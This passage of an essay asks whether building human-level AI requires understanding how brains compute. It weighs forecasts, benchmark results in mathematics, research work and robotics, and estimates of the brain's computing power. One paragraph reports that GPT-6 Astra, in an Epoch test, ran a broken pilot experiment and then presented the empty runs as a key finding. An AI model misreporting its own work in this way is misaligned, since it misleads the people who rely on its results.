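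The theory is also weaker than it was for aircraft. Researchers can predict fairly well how a language model's errors in predicting text will shrink as its size and training data grow, but they have no formula for predicting from that improvement whether the model could run a company. Forecasters therefore have less reason for trusting size and training time than aviators had for trusting engine power.

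Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence and wants a study of other machines that have a counterpart in nature. Such a study would need to include failures as well as successes. The differences between flight and intelligence weaken his prediction that AI will follow soon after networks reach a certain size. They weaken his criticism of the sceptics less, because even one success shows that engineers don't always have to understand how nature's version works first.

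In a 2022 paper, Zador and colleagues respond to the argument that AI researchers needn't study brains because engineers don't study birds to build better planes. They reply that pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that planes don't have to fly the way birds do. Someone who wanted a machine to fly through a dense forest and land gently on a branch would be wise to study birds closely. They say that AI, unlike aviation, does aim to match its natural counterpart.

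The historical point shows that biology can help, but Kokotajlo's data suggest that insight determined who flew first, not the decade in which it happened. The point about goals is stronger, though how strong depends on the goal. A household robot that can do whatever a person does with their hands is like the machine that lands on a branch, but a system that does nearly all the intellectual work people do may not need to work the way people do.

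### Replacing what nobody can explain

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), Byrnes accepts that brains may remain mysterious but denies that this is much of an obstacle to building AGI. He doubts that anyone will fully explain even the simplest worm's nervous system in the foreseeable future.

One of Byrnes's examples is a circuit that Adrian Thompson produced in the 1990s on a reprogrammable chip. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* compares his process to natural selection, in which the designs that work best survive and reproduce. The resulting circuit distinguished a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, using 37 logic gates and no clock. Byrnes reports that it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. Some of its transistors didn't act as on-off switches, and its parts seemed to affect one another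 through electromagnetic fields or the power supply.

A good physicist would need a long time to explain this circuit, but it is easy to replace. A program can count the cycles in a hundredth of a second, which will be about 10 for the low tone and 100 for the high one.

Byrnes makes the same point about a group of about 30 neurons in crustaceans. Decades of research have not fully explained how they work, but their function is to produce a rhythm, which a program can do in one line of code. He concludes that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why, and then write their own program to do it.

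In Marr's terms, the builder needs to know the problem but can invent a new procedure and use different parts. This approach works well for tones and rhythms because those problems are easy to state. Byrnes describes the job of the cortex as learning patterns, building a predictive model and choosing outputs that increase reward. That description isn't enough to write a working program, just as knowing that a cash register "handles sales" isn't enough to build one. He admits his confidence is a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

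With machine learning, builders can also produce a procedure without understanding how it works, either in the brain or in their own machine. They choose a network's structure, its training data and a measure of error, and training finds the procedure. The developers of language models could not have written down the procedures their models use, and still can't describe most of them. But builders still need a kind of network and a form of training that can find the procedure.

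### A missing idea or larger language models

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that language models will never be able to found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. People can do this, with brains whose design has to fit in a small genome. The same design enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which existed when it evolved. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple learning method that AI researchers haven't found yet. He writes that neuroscientists have dozens of theories about the layers of the cortex, but that the theories disagree and the simulations based on them have no practical use.

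Byrnes agrees with Zador that current AI lacks something important, and with Kokotajlo that this doesn't mean powerful AI is far away. He guesses that the missing method could train a human-level system on a single gaming graphics card. He thinks that once the method produced impressive results, at most 30 person-years of further work would take it well beyond human ability. He roughly estimates that this will happen in 5 to 25 years. The hardware figure depends on his disputed views about what the brain computes. But his position shows that ignorance of the brain can lead a forecaster to expect sudden progress as well as slow progress.

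Byrnes cited the Riemann hypothesis to explain how so many researchers could miss a simple idea. This problem about prime numbers had been open for over 150 years despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that a simple answer can take a long time to find, because many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to discover. The comparison shows that researchers could have missed a simple method, but it doesn't show that one exists. Byrnes also predicted that language models will help researchers find the new method only as ordinary software does. That may underrate the models, since they already solve open problems in mathematics, as Zador and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper.

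### Living cells and the price of electricity

In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that the obstacle is the brain's material. Chirimuuta calls a system practically medium independent if it has a formal description that can feasibly be run on a fundamentally different material and that accounts for everything the system is known to do. Artificial networks are feasible to run but leave out most of what brains do. A simulation of every molecule might leave nothing out, but it would not be feasible to run.

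Chirimuuta doubts that any description of the brain can meet both conditions, and uses a signalling arm to explain why. An arm that is either up or down conveys one bit. If observers can distinguish 16 angles, the same arm conveys four bits, but the code depends on how arms move. Brains had to use energy sparingly, so evolution would have exploited every useful property of living cells, including their chemistry. A system that relies on its material in this way takes a lot of resources to reproduce in a different material. Chirimuuta concludes that human-like AGI on digital hardware "is not feasible".

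The arm example also reveals a gap in the argument. Four arms that can only be up or down convey the same four bits as one arm with 16 positions, so changing the code takes four times as many arms but is still possible. Because evolution favors efficient use of resources, there is reason to think that other materials would require more resources, but we can't infer how much more. For chemical reactions the increase could be enormous, but it matters only if a machine has to reproduce the reactions rather than what they achieve. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much molecular detail a model can omit, and suggests estimating how much computation the chemistry would require.

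The conclusion is also limited to human-like AGI, by which Chirimuuta means a system that has the whole range of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating the brain's algorithms. The argument does not rule out an "alien form of information processing" that does the same work differently, which would be enough for practical equivalence.

Efficiency still affects what machines cost to run. In a reply to a comment on his 2020 post, Byrnes estimated that a computer could use about 10,000 times as much power as a brain before its electricity cost as much as a worker on his local minimum wage. A brain uses about 20 watts, so the computer would use about 200 kilowatts, which costs about $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

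This estimate leaves out the price of the computer. Suppose the hardware costs 30,000 dollars for each kilowatt it draws and runs continuously for five years, or about 44,000 hours. That adds 68 cents to the 10 cents for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. Twenty dollars an hour then pays for about 26 kilowatts, which is a smaller margin but still 1,300 times the power of a brain.

In their 2026 paper, Zador and colleagues estimate that training a leading language model takes around 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, some 14,000 times what a brain uses in its first 20 years. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, this electricity costs 5 million dollars, a small part of the total cost, which they put at hundreds of millions. Developers can also spread the cost over every copy of the model. High energy use therefore limits who can train such systems and how many copies can run, more than whether anyone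 can build one. It is a much harder constraint for a robot that has to carry its own battery.

### What neuroscience has contributed to AI

If AI's main advances had all come from studying brains, we would have reason to expect the next one to come from there too. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning, credits breakthroughs in neuroscience with enabling much of deep learning. The early record supports this, since the artificial unit and the perceptron began as models of neurons. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) also traces Hopfield networks, which store memories as stable patterns of activity, to Hebb's idea about synapses.

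Vision is the clearest case. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at a particular angle and place, and others that respond to the same angle over a wider area. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers of these two types. Yann LeCun and others later trained similar networks with backpropagation, which led to the convolutional networks that transformed image recognition in the 2010s. The idea took about half a century to have its full effect, and it needed a training method that most neuroscientists thought brains could not use.

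AI has also influenced neuroscience. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, drew on experiments with animals. But AI researchers developed a version that predicts the whole range of possible rewards, instead of only the average, before neuroscientists found signs of it in dopamine cells.

The brain's influence on current systems is harder to establish. The 2026 paper traces the attention mechanism in transformers to the way the cortex selects relevant inputs, whereas the 2022 paper says only that attention in the brain "loosely inspired" such networks. Both accounts are compatible with Zador's view that transformers hardly resemble the brain, since an idea from biology can change beyond recognition. But in that case a builder needs only a hint from the brain and doesn't have to understand it.

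Recent discoveries have had less effect. *The brain as a blueprint* lists several that AI researchers have yet to adopt, including a fast form of plasticity and the circuits formed by inhibitory neurons. The 2026 paper also treats memory systems that learn at different speeds as a goal for the next five years. Meanwhile, engineers have expanded prompts from thousands of tokens to millions and given models access to documents and databases. Zador and colleagues call these workarounds because they don't change what the model has learned. They may be right, but engineers won't need the biological solution if a workaround performs well enough.

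Chips that imitate spiking neurons borrow more directly from the brain. Intel's Loihi 2 computes only when a spike arrives, which saves a great deal of energy when few neurons are active. Its wider use depends on algorithms designed for spikes, and mainstream models run on graphics processors instead. Many of those models have become sparser in another way, by using only a fraction of their weights for each word.

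Zador and colleagues also hope to learn new principles from simulated brains with simulated bodies. They think a coarse simulation of a mouse brain is feasible within five years, and they aim for a primate version in ten years and a working human version in twenty. Meanwhile, companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI systems that don't depend on these simulations.

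## Judging equivalence by performance alone

People who think engineers can build an equivalent of the brain without knowing how it computes usually think testers can judge equivalence without knowing this either. They care about practical equivalence, which means doing the tasks a brain does, equally well, with a reasonable amount of hardware, energy and data. An outsider can observe all of this. If a machine does the same jobs as a person, equally well and with no more resources, the two are practically equivalent for those jobs, whatever happens inside either of them. Employers judge accountants in the same way, without knowing how their brains do arithmetic.

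On this view, the critics ask for the wrong evidence. Knowing what brains compute would help show that a machine works as a brain does, but a customer doesn't need to know whether it does. The critics can reply that very different processes may produce the same behaviour, and that a test covers only the tasks in it.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. After the judge's second remark, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and so on. The machine would pass any hour-long test of conversation, but Block concluded that it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers have done all the thinking.

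The example refutes the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to behave sensibly. It is a weaker objection to judging by performance, because someone who only wants sensible replies would get them.

But nobody could build the table. Suppose the judge has ten sensible choices for each word. After 80 words, which take a few minutes to type, the programmers would need to have prepared for 10^80 different inputs, about the number of atoms in the observable universe.

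A real test is more informative than Block's example suggests, because a real machine has limited storage. A language model with a trillion 16-bit weights occupies 2 terabytes, enough for 20 billion replies of 100 bytes. If it can handle 80 words on any subject the judge chooses, it can have stored only a tiny fraction of the possible replies, so it must have a procedure that works on cases nobody prepared. The test does not show what that procedure is or whether brains use it.

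Small tables are a practical problem, though. A published test with 300 questions needs only 300 entries, and a model can memorise the answers if its training text contained them. Ng's proposed test avoids this by keeping the tasks secret. Unsolved mathematical problems avoid it too, since there is no answer to memorise.

### What a run of successes establishes

Suppose a machine completes 300 tasks without a failure. If it fails at a rate of p, the probability of such a run is

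(1 − p)^300

A machine that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 0.049 probability of completing 300 independent tasks without a failure. A machine that fails more often is even less likely to do so, so a tester who sees no failures in 300 tasks can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. At this confidence level, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks. Establishing a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tasks without a failure.

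The calculation assumes that the tester drew the tasks at random from the same pool as the machine's future work. A bookkeeping program might get every account that uses two currencies wrong and all others right. If one account in 1,000 uses two currencies, the program has a 74 per cent chance of getting through 300 random accounts without a mistake. Its failure rate in that pool is below 1 per cent, but a firm that trades mostly abroad could find most of its accounts wrong.

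Experiments with robots also show that performance on a few tasks can overstate a model's ability. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that letting OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra study recorded demonstrations first raised its success rate from 70.8 to 90.8 per cent on four simulated robot tasks close to those demonstrations. The benefit shrank as tasks became less like the demonstrations. On real robots, safety and mechanical limits also made it harder for the model to recover from mistakes by trying again.

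Knowing how a machine works can justify claims about inputs that were never tested. There are 10^20 ways to add two ten-digit numbers, and a cash register doing a billion sums per second would need over 3,000 years to try them all. But each column only has to add two digits and a possible carry, which makes 200 cases. An engineer who checks those cases in every column, and checks that each carry reaches the next column, can conclude that the register will add every pair correctly.

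Nobody can vouch for a language model in this way today, because its developers can't describe most of the procedures it learned in training, and nobody can do it for a person either. A driving examiner watches someone for less than an hour and then licenses them for decades, relying on experience rather than neuroscience. Most people who passed the test earlier went on to drive tolerably on roads and in weather it didn't cover.

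That experience is with people, and it applies to a machine only if the machine's abilities occur together as a person's do. Proof that the machine worked like a brain would be a good reason to expect this, which is the best argument for wanting such proof. But neuroscientists can't supply it yet, because they can explain the procedures of only a few small neural circuits.

Knowing how the machine works is more useful at present. For example, a standard language model's weights stay fixed after training, so engineers can predict without a test that it won't by itself retain what it learns from a prompt.

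### Mathematics

A tester doesn't have to trust a machine if someone can check each result, as mathematicians can with a proof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 while working with internal Claude models at the AI company Anthropic. Byrnes had used this problem in 2025 to illustrate how long researchers can go without finding an answer. Alpöge and Claude also posted a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports that the checking took less than 48 hours.

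To see whether this was an isolated success, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for one year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The AI systems therefore did not succeed mainly by searching for counterexamples, which might suit brute force.

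A count of successes doesn't show how often a system fails. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 open problems and in October released results on 372 of them. Of these, 63 per cent were full solutions and 27 per cent covered special cases, so the model fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems it tried.

A failure rate means little without a human figure for the same tasks. A rate of 94 per cent would be unacceptable in bookkeeping, but this pool consisted of problems that no mathematician had solved.

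Leech and colleagues put the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost about 17 times that, or $1,700 to $17,000. This is at most a few months of a mathematician's salary, so this kind of work is already affordable. Some of the output contained errors, and by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the results.

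Even before these results, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* called AI's work on open problems "an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. One success is enough to prove such a claim, and later failures can't undo it, but showing that a system is reliable takes far more evidence.

Mathematicians also do more than prove theorems. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) reports that AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours, but estimates that it raises overall productivity by only about 50 per cent. The rest of the work includes thinking of theorems worth proving and reorganising the results to make them clear. We would expect a 50 per cent gain if the parts that AI speeds up used to take a third of the time and now take almost none.

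In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) argues that people will still have to decide which mathematics is worthwhile, because "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*." This claim is about whose judgment counts and would hold however well machines performed, so it isn't evidence of a gap in their abilities.

### Ordinary research work

Most work is harder to check than a proof. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, therefore tested models on jobs its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a round of tests from October in which graders used the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The top-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged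 65 per cent. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model had scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of exploring unfamiliar environments. It beat the human baseline for action efficiency on 96 per cent of the levels. The environments were new to the model, but they all belonged to one kind of test. Its success there did not carry over to judging its own research, although we would expect a person who learned new environments that well to notice a broken experiment.

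Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported results in November for six models, including newer versions of both leaders. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempts and prefer their own output to better human work.

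Epoch's method makes progress look slower than it is. The group dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops every task that machines master, its scores can stay low while people give machines more and more work.

Whole projects are harder than single tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on a test that uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. When the test came out, the best AI agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects. Fable 5, an earlier model than those in Epoch's tests, later reached 15.8 per cent. Better supporting software may account for some of the improvement.

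A model can get high marks for quality and still complete few projects. If a project has ten requirements and a model meets each of them 82 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 14 per cent of the time.

### Bodily control

The unevenness is greatest when models have to move a body. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new room with different lighting and layout.

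GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, followed by Fable 5.2 with 43. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart or walking to a goal, and these four tasks account for 40 of its successes. No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack.

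Allowing for chance variation, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on these ten tasks is between about 51 and 70 per cent. That range does not apply to a new task, such as making a bed. To predict how the model would do on a new task, a tester has a sample of ten tasks, not 100, and those ten were not chosen at random from all household jobs.

On real robots, success rates are lower but rising fast. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports a test of 16 tasks on a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time, compared with 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks in another real-robot test. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing.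 A person paid $20 an hour would earn $10 in that time, so the model is more expensive than a person as well as less successful.

The embodied Turing test sets a stricter standard by requiring a machine to behave indistinguishably from a real animal. In their 2022 paper, Zador and colleagues suggested starting with worms and flies, then moving on to fish, rodents and finally primates, using video recordings of living animals for comparison. They wrote that no system was close to passing and that machines couldn't even walk to a shelf, take down a chess set, set up the pieces and play. The simulated humanoid's tasks include separate parts of this sequence, such as walking to a goal and moving a piece to give checkmate, but not the whole sequence.

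The embodied Turing test also judges a machine without considering what happens inside it. Its supporters agree with supporters of practical equivalence that behaviour can be enough to judge equivalence, but disagree about which behaviour matters. Their test is stricter than practical equivalence, because a machine that used a digger to build a better dam than a beaver's would fail it.

The stricter standard comes from a belief that intelligence grows out of controlling a body. In a contribution to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the neuroscientist Brunton notes that the only systems people agree are intelligent have bodies, and infers that giving AI a body may be a necessary step. But those systems also eat and sleep, so they can all share a feature that intelligence doesn't require.

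### What the neuron comparisons would have predicted

Someone who knew only how artificial units compare with neurons could not have predicted this pattern. The comparison gives the same ratio for every task, whether that is four weights per synapse or 1,000 units per neuron. A higher ratio suggests that machines are further behind brains at everything.

Neuron counts in animals would have wrongly suggested that artificial networks would achieve skilled movement long before advanced mathematics. Flies walk, groom and land on ceilings, but only people prove theorems. At 1,000 artificial units per neuron, the 127,400 neurons in the simulated fly brain correspond to about 127 million units, while a human brain corresponds to 86 trillion.

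Evolutionary history was a better guide to AI's progress in movement than in mathematics. In 2022, Zador and colleagues warned that basic abilities which animals acquire effortlessly are "deceptively challenging for AI", and the laundry results support this. But machines mastered mathematics before those abilities, the reverse of the evolutionary order.

Epoch's results also fit a comparison with people based on learning instead of neurons. Hong and colleagues found that models did worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined work such as coding. Fable 5.1, for instance, produced a cluttered chart even after receiving many examples of Epoch's graphic style. A forecaster who knew that people learn from much less data than models could have expected this kind of trouble, but not its severity.

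Experts on the tasks were also surprised. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that one of OpenAI's October results was something he had considered "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that a technique from his research appeared in the solutions to two very different problems. People who compared neurons were therefore not alone in failing to foresee the results. Part of the explanation may be that mathematics has many written examples and a reliable way to check answers, whereas people rarely write down what they feel during physical tasks, such as pulling a shirt off a chair.

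### Untested tasks, long projects and future systems

On tasks where performance has been measured, the results show whether models match people without assuming anything about how brains compute. Models can prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, but they can't yet do Epoch's research as well as its staff. Learning how neurons compute could explain these results, but it wouldn't change them.

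The more an untested task differs from the tested ones, the less certain we can be how well a network will perform it. People who do well at one task often do well at another, but this inference is unreliable for machines. A machine that could prove the Riemann hypothesis might still be unable to load a dishwasher. The best remedy is to test more kinds of task, chosen by someone other than the developer, since many more trials of a task already tested would add almost nothing.

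Small errors can also accumulate over a long project, which is a different problem. A machine that has passed 300 tasks without a failure may still have a failure rate as high as 1 per cent. If a project has 100 stages and any uncorrected failure ruins it, the machine might finish only 37 per cent of the time.

Machines can avoid much of this if they notice their mistakes. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that the success rate on one set of simulated tasks roughly tripled, to 81.9 per cent, when the model had ten times as many steps, because it could detect failed actions and try again. But it could not reliably recover from irreversible mistakes, and it tended to lose track of progress when a job had many parts.

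Testing models directly on long projects is slow. Byrnes predicts that language models will never build a company with a billion dollars in annual revenue. Testing this prediction on any one model could take years, and developers would have replaced the model long before the trial ended.

A test of today's systems also doesn't show what later ones will be unable to do. 量子位 reports that models before GPT-6.2 Astra failed to unfold a T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts on the two-armed robot. The same arithmetic as before puts their success rate below about 2 per cent, yet GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded. Forecasters try to anticipate such changes by extending trends in test scores. Knowing why the earlier models failed might have shown whether the obstacle was likely to last, but the number of failures could not.

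## Estimates of the brain's computing power

Tests show what current systems can do, but not how much computing power a machine would need to match a person at everything. The human brain is the only known thing with that range of abilities, so some forecasters estimate its computing power and compare it with that of computers. They usually express it in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation.

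Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil used such estimates to predict when computers would become as powerful as brains. Both recognised that a powerful computer also needs the right software. The best-known estimate is in Carlsmith's (2020) *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which instead wanted to know when AI would match people. In machine learning, training produces the software, and training a system means running it many times. The computing power needed to run a system therefore helps to estimate the computing power needed to train it. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra based a forecast on this link.

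### What the number means

Carlsmith looked for a number of FLOP/s large enough for any cognitive task a brain can do. He compared this to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. A builder could work out how many bricks would do the job of the steel and be confident that this number is enough. But a better design might need far fewer, and there is no clear answer to how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to.

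The estimate therefore doesn't measure the brain, which may do nothing that resembles floating-point arithmetic. It also doesn't explain how to build a machine that matches the brain, because it assumes that someone already has the right software and a computer with enough memory and fast enough connections to keep its processors busy.

Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts. They disagreed partly because they started from different assumptions. Some accept a simple model of the neuron until evidence shows it leaves out something important, while others assume that biological detail matters until someone shows it doesn't. Nobody can yet record all of a neuron's inputs in a living animal, so it is hard to prove either group wrong.

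### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the cost of modelling the brain's parts. A process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals that the cell sends. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out the rest of the cell's biology. The main part of the calculation is

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOPs per spike at each synapse

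Carlsmith puts the number of synapses at 10^14 to 10^15. Neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, but their average rate is much lower because spikes use a lot of energy. According to one analysis he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. He assumes an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which implies that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second.

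The simplest model needs one FLOP each time a spike arrives at a synapse, because a spike is all-or-nothing and the computer only has to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per arrival for possible complications, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Working out when each neuron fires adds a similar amount, if it takes 100 to a million FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons. He thinks learning plausibly fits within the same range, and that neuromodulators, glia and other signals add little because they are slower, less precise or less common than spikes. Some of the experts disagreed.

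Ignorance about neurons has the largest effect on the number of FLOPs per spike. The table fixes the other two factors at 10^14 synapses and one spike per second. The figure of 40 comes from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, and the figure of 1,000 for dendrites comes from Kurzweil's estimate for a detailed simulation.

| What the model does | FLOPs per synapse per second | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
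| Adds a weight when a spike arrives | 1 | 10^14 |
| Follows each spike's effect as it rises and fades | 40 | 4 × 10^15 |
| Allows for interactions on the dendrites | 1,000 | 10^17 |
| Updates every synapse each millisecond, with or without a spike | 1,000 | 10^17 |

Networks that copy single neurons give higher estimates. If each of the 10 million weights in Beniaguev and colleagues' network needs one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, one neuron takes 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s and 86 billion neurons take 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. With the 5,329 parameters of Spieler and colleagues' smallest copy, the total falls to about 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), only about 16 billion neurons are in the cerebral cortex. If only those neurons needed a copy of that size, and the simpler neurons elsewhere needed little computation, the total would be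 about 1.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

Simulating the brain's chemistry would take far more computing power. Carlsmith cites estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that range from 10^15 FLOP/s to simulate whole populations of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s to simulate the random behaviour of single molecules.

### Carlsmith's other methods

The functional method estimates the computing power a machine needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole brain. A network called EfficientNet-B2 takes about 10^9 FLOPs to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures per second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. In one version of the calculation, Carlsmith multiplied this by 100, to 10^12, because the network doesn't fully match human vision. He then guessed that the task uses 1 per cent of the visual cortex, which has 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons.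 The task would then use between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain's capacity, so the whole brain would come to 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other guesses give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. Carlsmith calls these guesses "very made-up" in a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020).

Estimates based on the retina vary even more. Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, and concluded that a computer could do its job with 10^9 calculations per second. The retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light, and networks that predict its output more fully take perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. The whole brain would need between 1,000 and a million times as much, depending on how one compares the retina with the rest of the brain. Estimates for the whole brain therefore range from 10^12 to 10^20 calculations per second.

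The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so even an ideal computer using the same power could do no more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The brain could in theory exceed this figure by computing while erasing very few bits, but it probably operates far below the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, points out that nerves carrying simple signals, such as one to kick a leg, use far more energy than the principle requires.

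The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. The research group AI Impacts estimated that 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 spikes cross synapses each second. It treated each crossing as one step along a link in a network, and engineers also measure how many such steps supercomputers make per second. Eight leading supercomputers did 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second, and the same ratio gives the brain 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The AI researcher Paul Christiano judged the brain's communication to be similar to or worse than that of a single V100, a graphics processor that does about 10^14 FLOP/s. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100, and Carlsmith had not checked either.

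Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Computers with 10^15 FLOP/s already existed in 2020, but he warned that this did not mean human-level AI was near. Creating the software might be extremely hard, and training it could take resources nobody has, even if many people could afford to run the finished system.

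### Dettmers's case for a much higher figure

In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued that a single neuron does about as much as a whole convolutional network, largely because of spikes in its dendrites. Dettmers's estimate was

8.6 × 10^10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 10^21 FLOP/s

The first two numbers are the number of neurons in the brain and the number of times each one fires per second. The brackets cover 10,000 synapses and 250 dendritic branches, each over five time steps. Dettmers called the result a lower bound because it leaves out glia, electrical synapses and changes in gene activity. Dettmers concluded from this estimate, and from limits on how fast large computers can move data, that a technological singularity, a runaway advance driven by superhuman AI, was unlikely this century.

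Steven Byrnes replied in 2021, in *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, that the formula multiplies quantities that it should add. A signal at a synapse first affects its own branch, and the cell then combines the branches. This takes about 10,000 + 250 calculations, whereas pairing every synapse with every branch takes 2.5 million. Byrnes also argued that a program can store the neuron's current state and update it, which avoids 25 separate calculations for the pairs of time steps. Finally, most synapses are inactive at any moment, which lowers the figure roughly another tenfold. Together, these corrections reduce it by a factor of about 50,000, to 2 × 10^16. Byrnes offered this as an objection to 10^21, not as his own estimate. In December 2025, he wrote that he was more confident in the objection than ever.

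Even a correct figure for simulating a brain would not show that AI needs that much power, as a commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out. To show that AI is out of reach, Dettmers needs the minimum computing power for any machine that does the same work. Dettmers expected no shortcut because limited energy forced evolution to make brains efficient, which is much the same reason Chirimuuta gives. But evolution could only optimise brains built from cells.

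Recent mathematics gives another reason to doubt the figure. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI's October results took at most $1,000 of computing each. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives a peak speed of about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s for a leading AI chip of 2026, using low-precision numbers. If renting one costs $10 an hour, $1,000 buys at most 1.8 × 10^22 FLOPs. A brain would do that much in 17 seconds if Dettmers's figure were right, yet mathematicians had failed to solve these problems. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would need about seven months. The comparison leaves out training, as Dettmers's estimate also does, and it applies only to mathematics. Other tasks, such as doing the laundry, might require much more computing power from a machine.

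### Cannell's argument from efficiency

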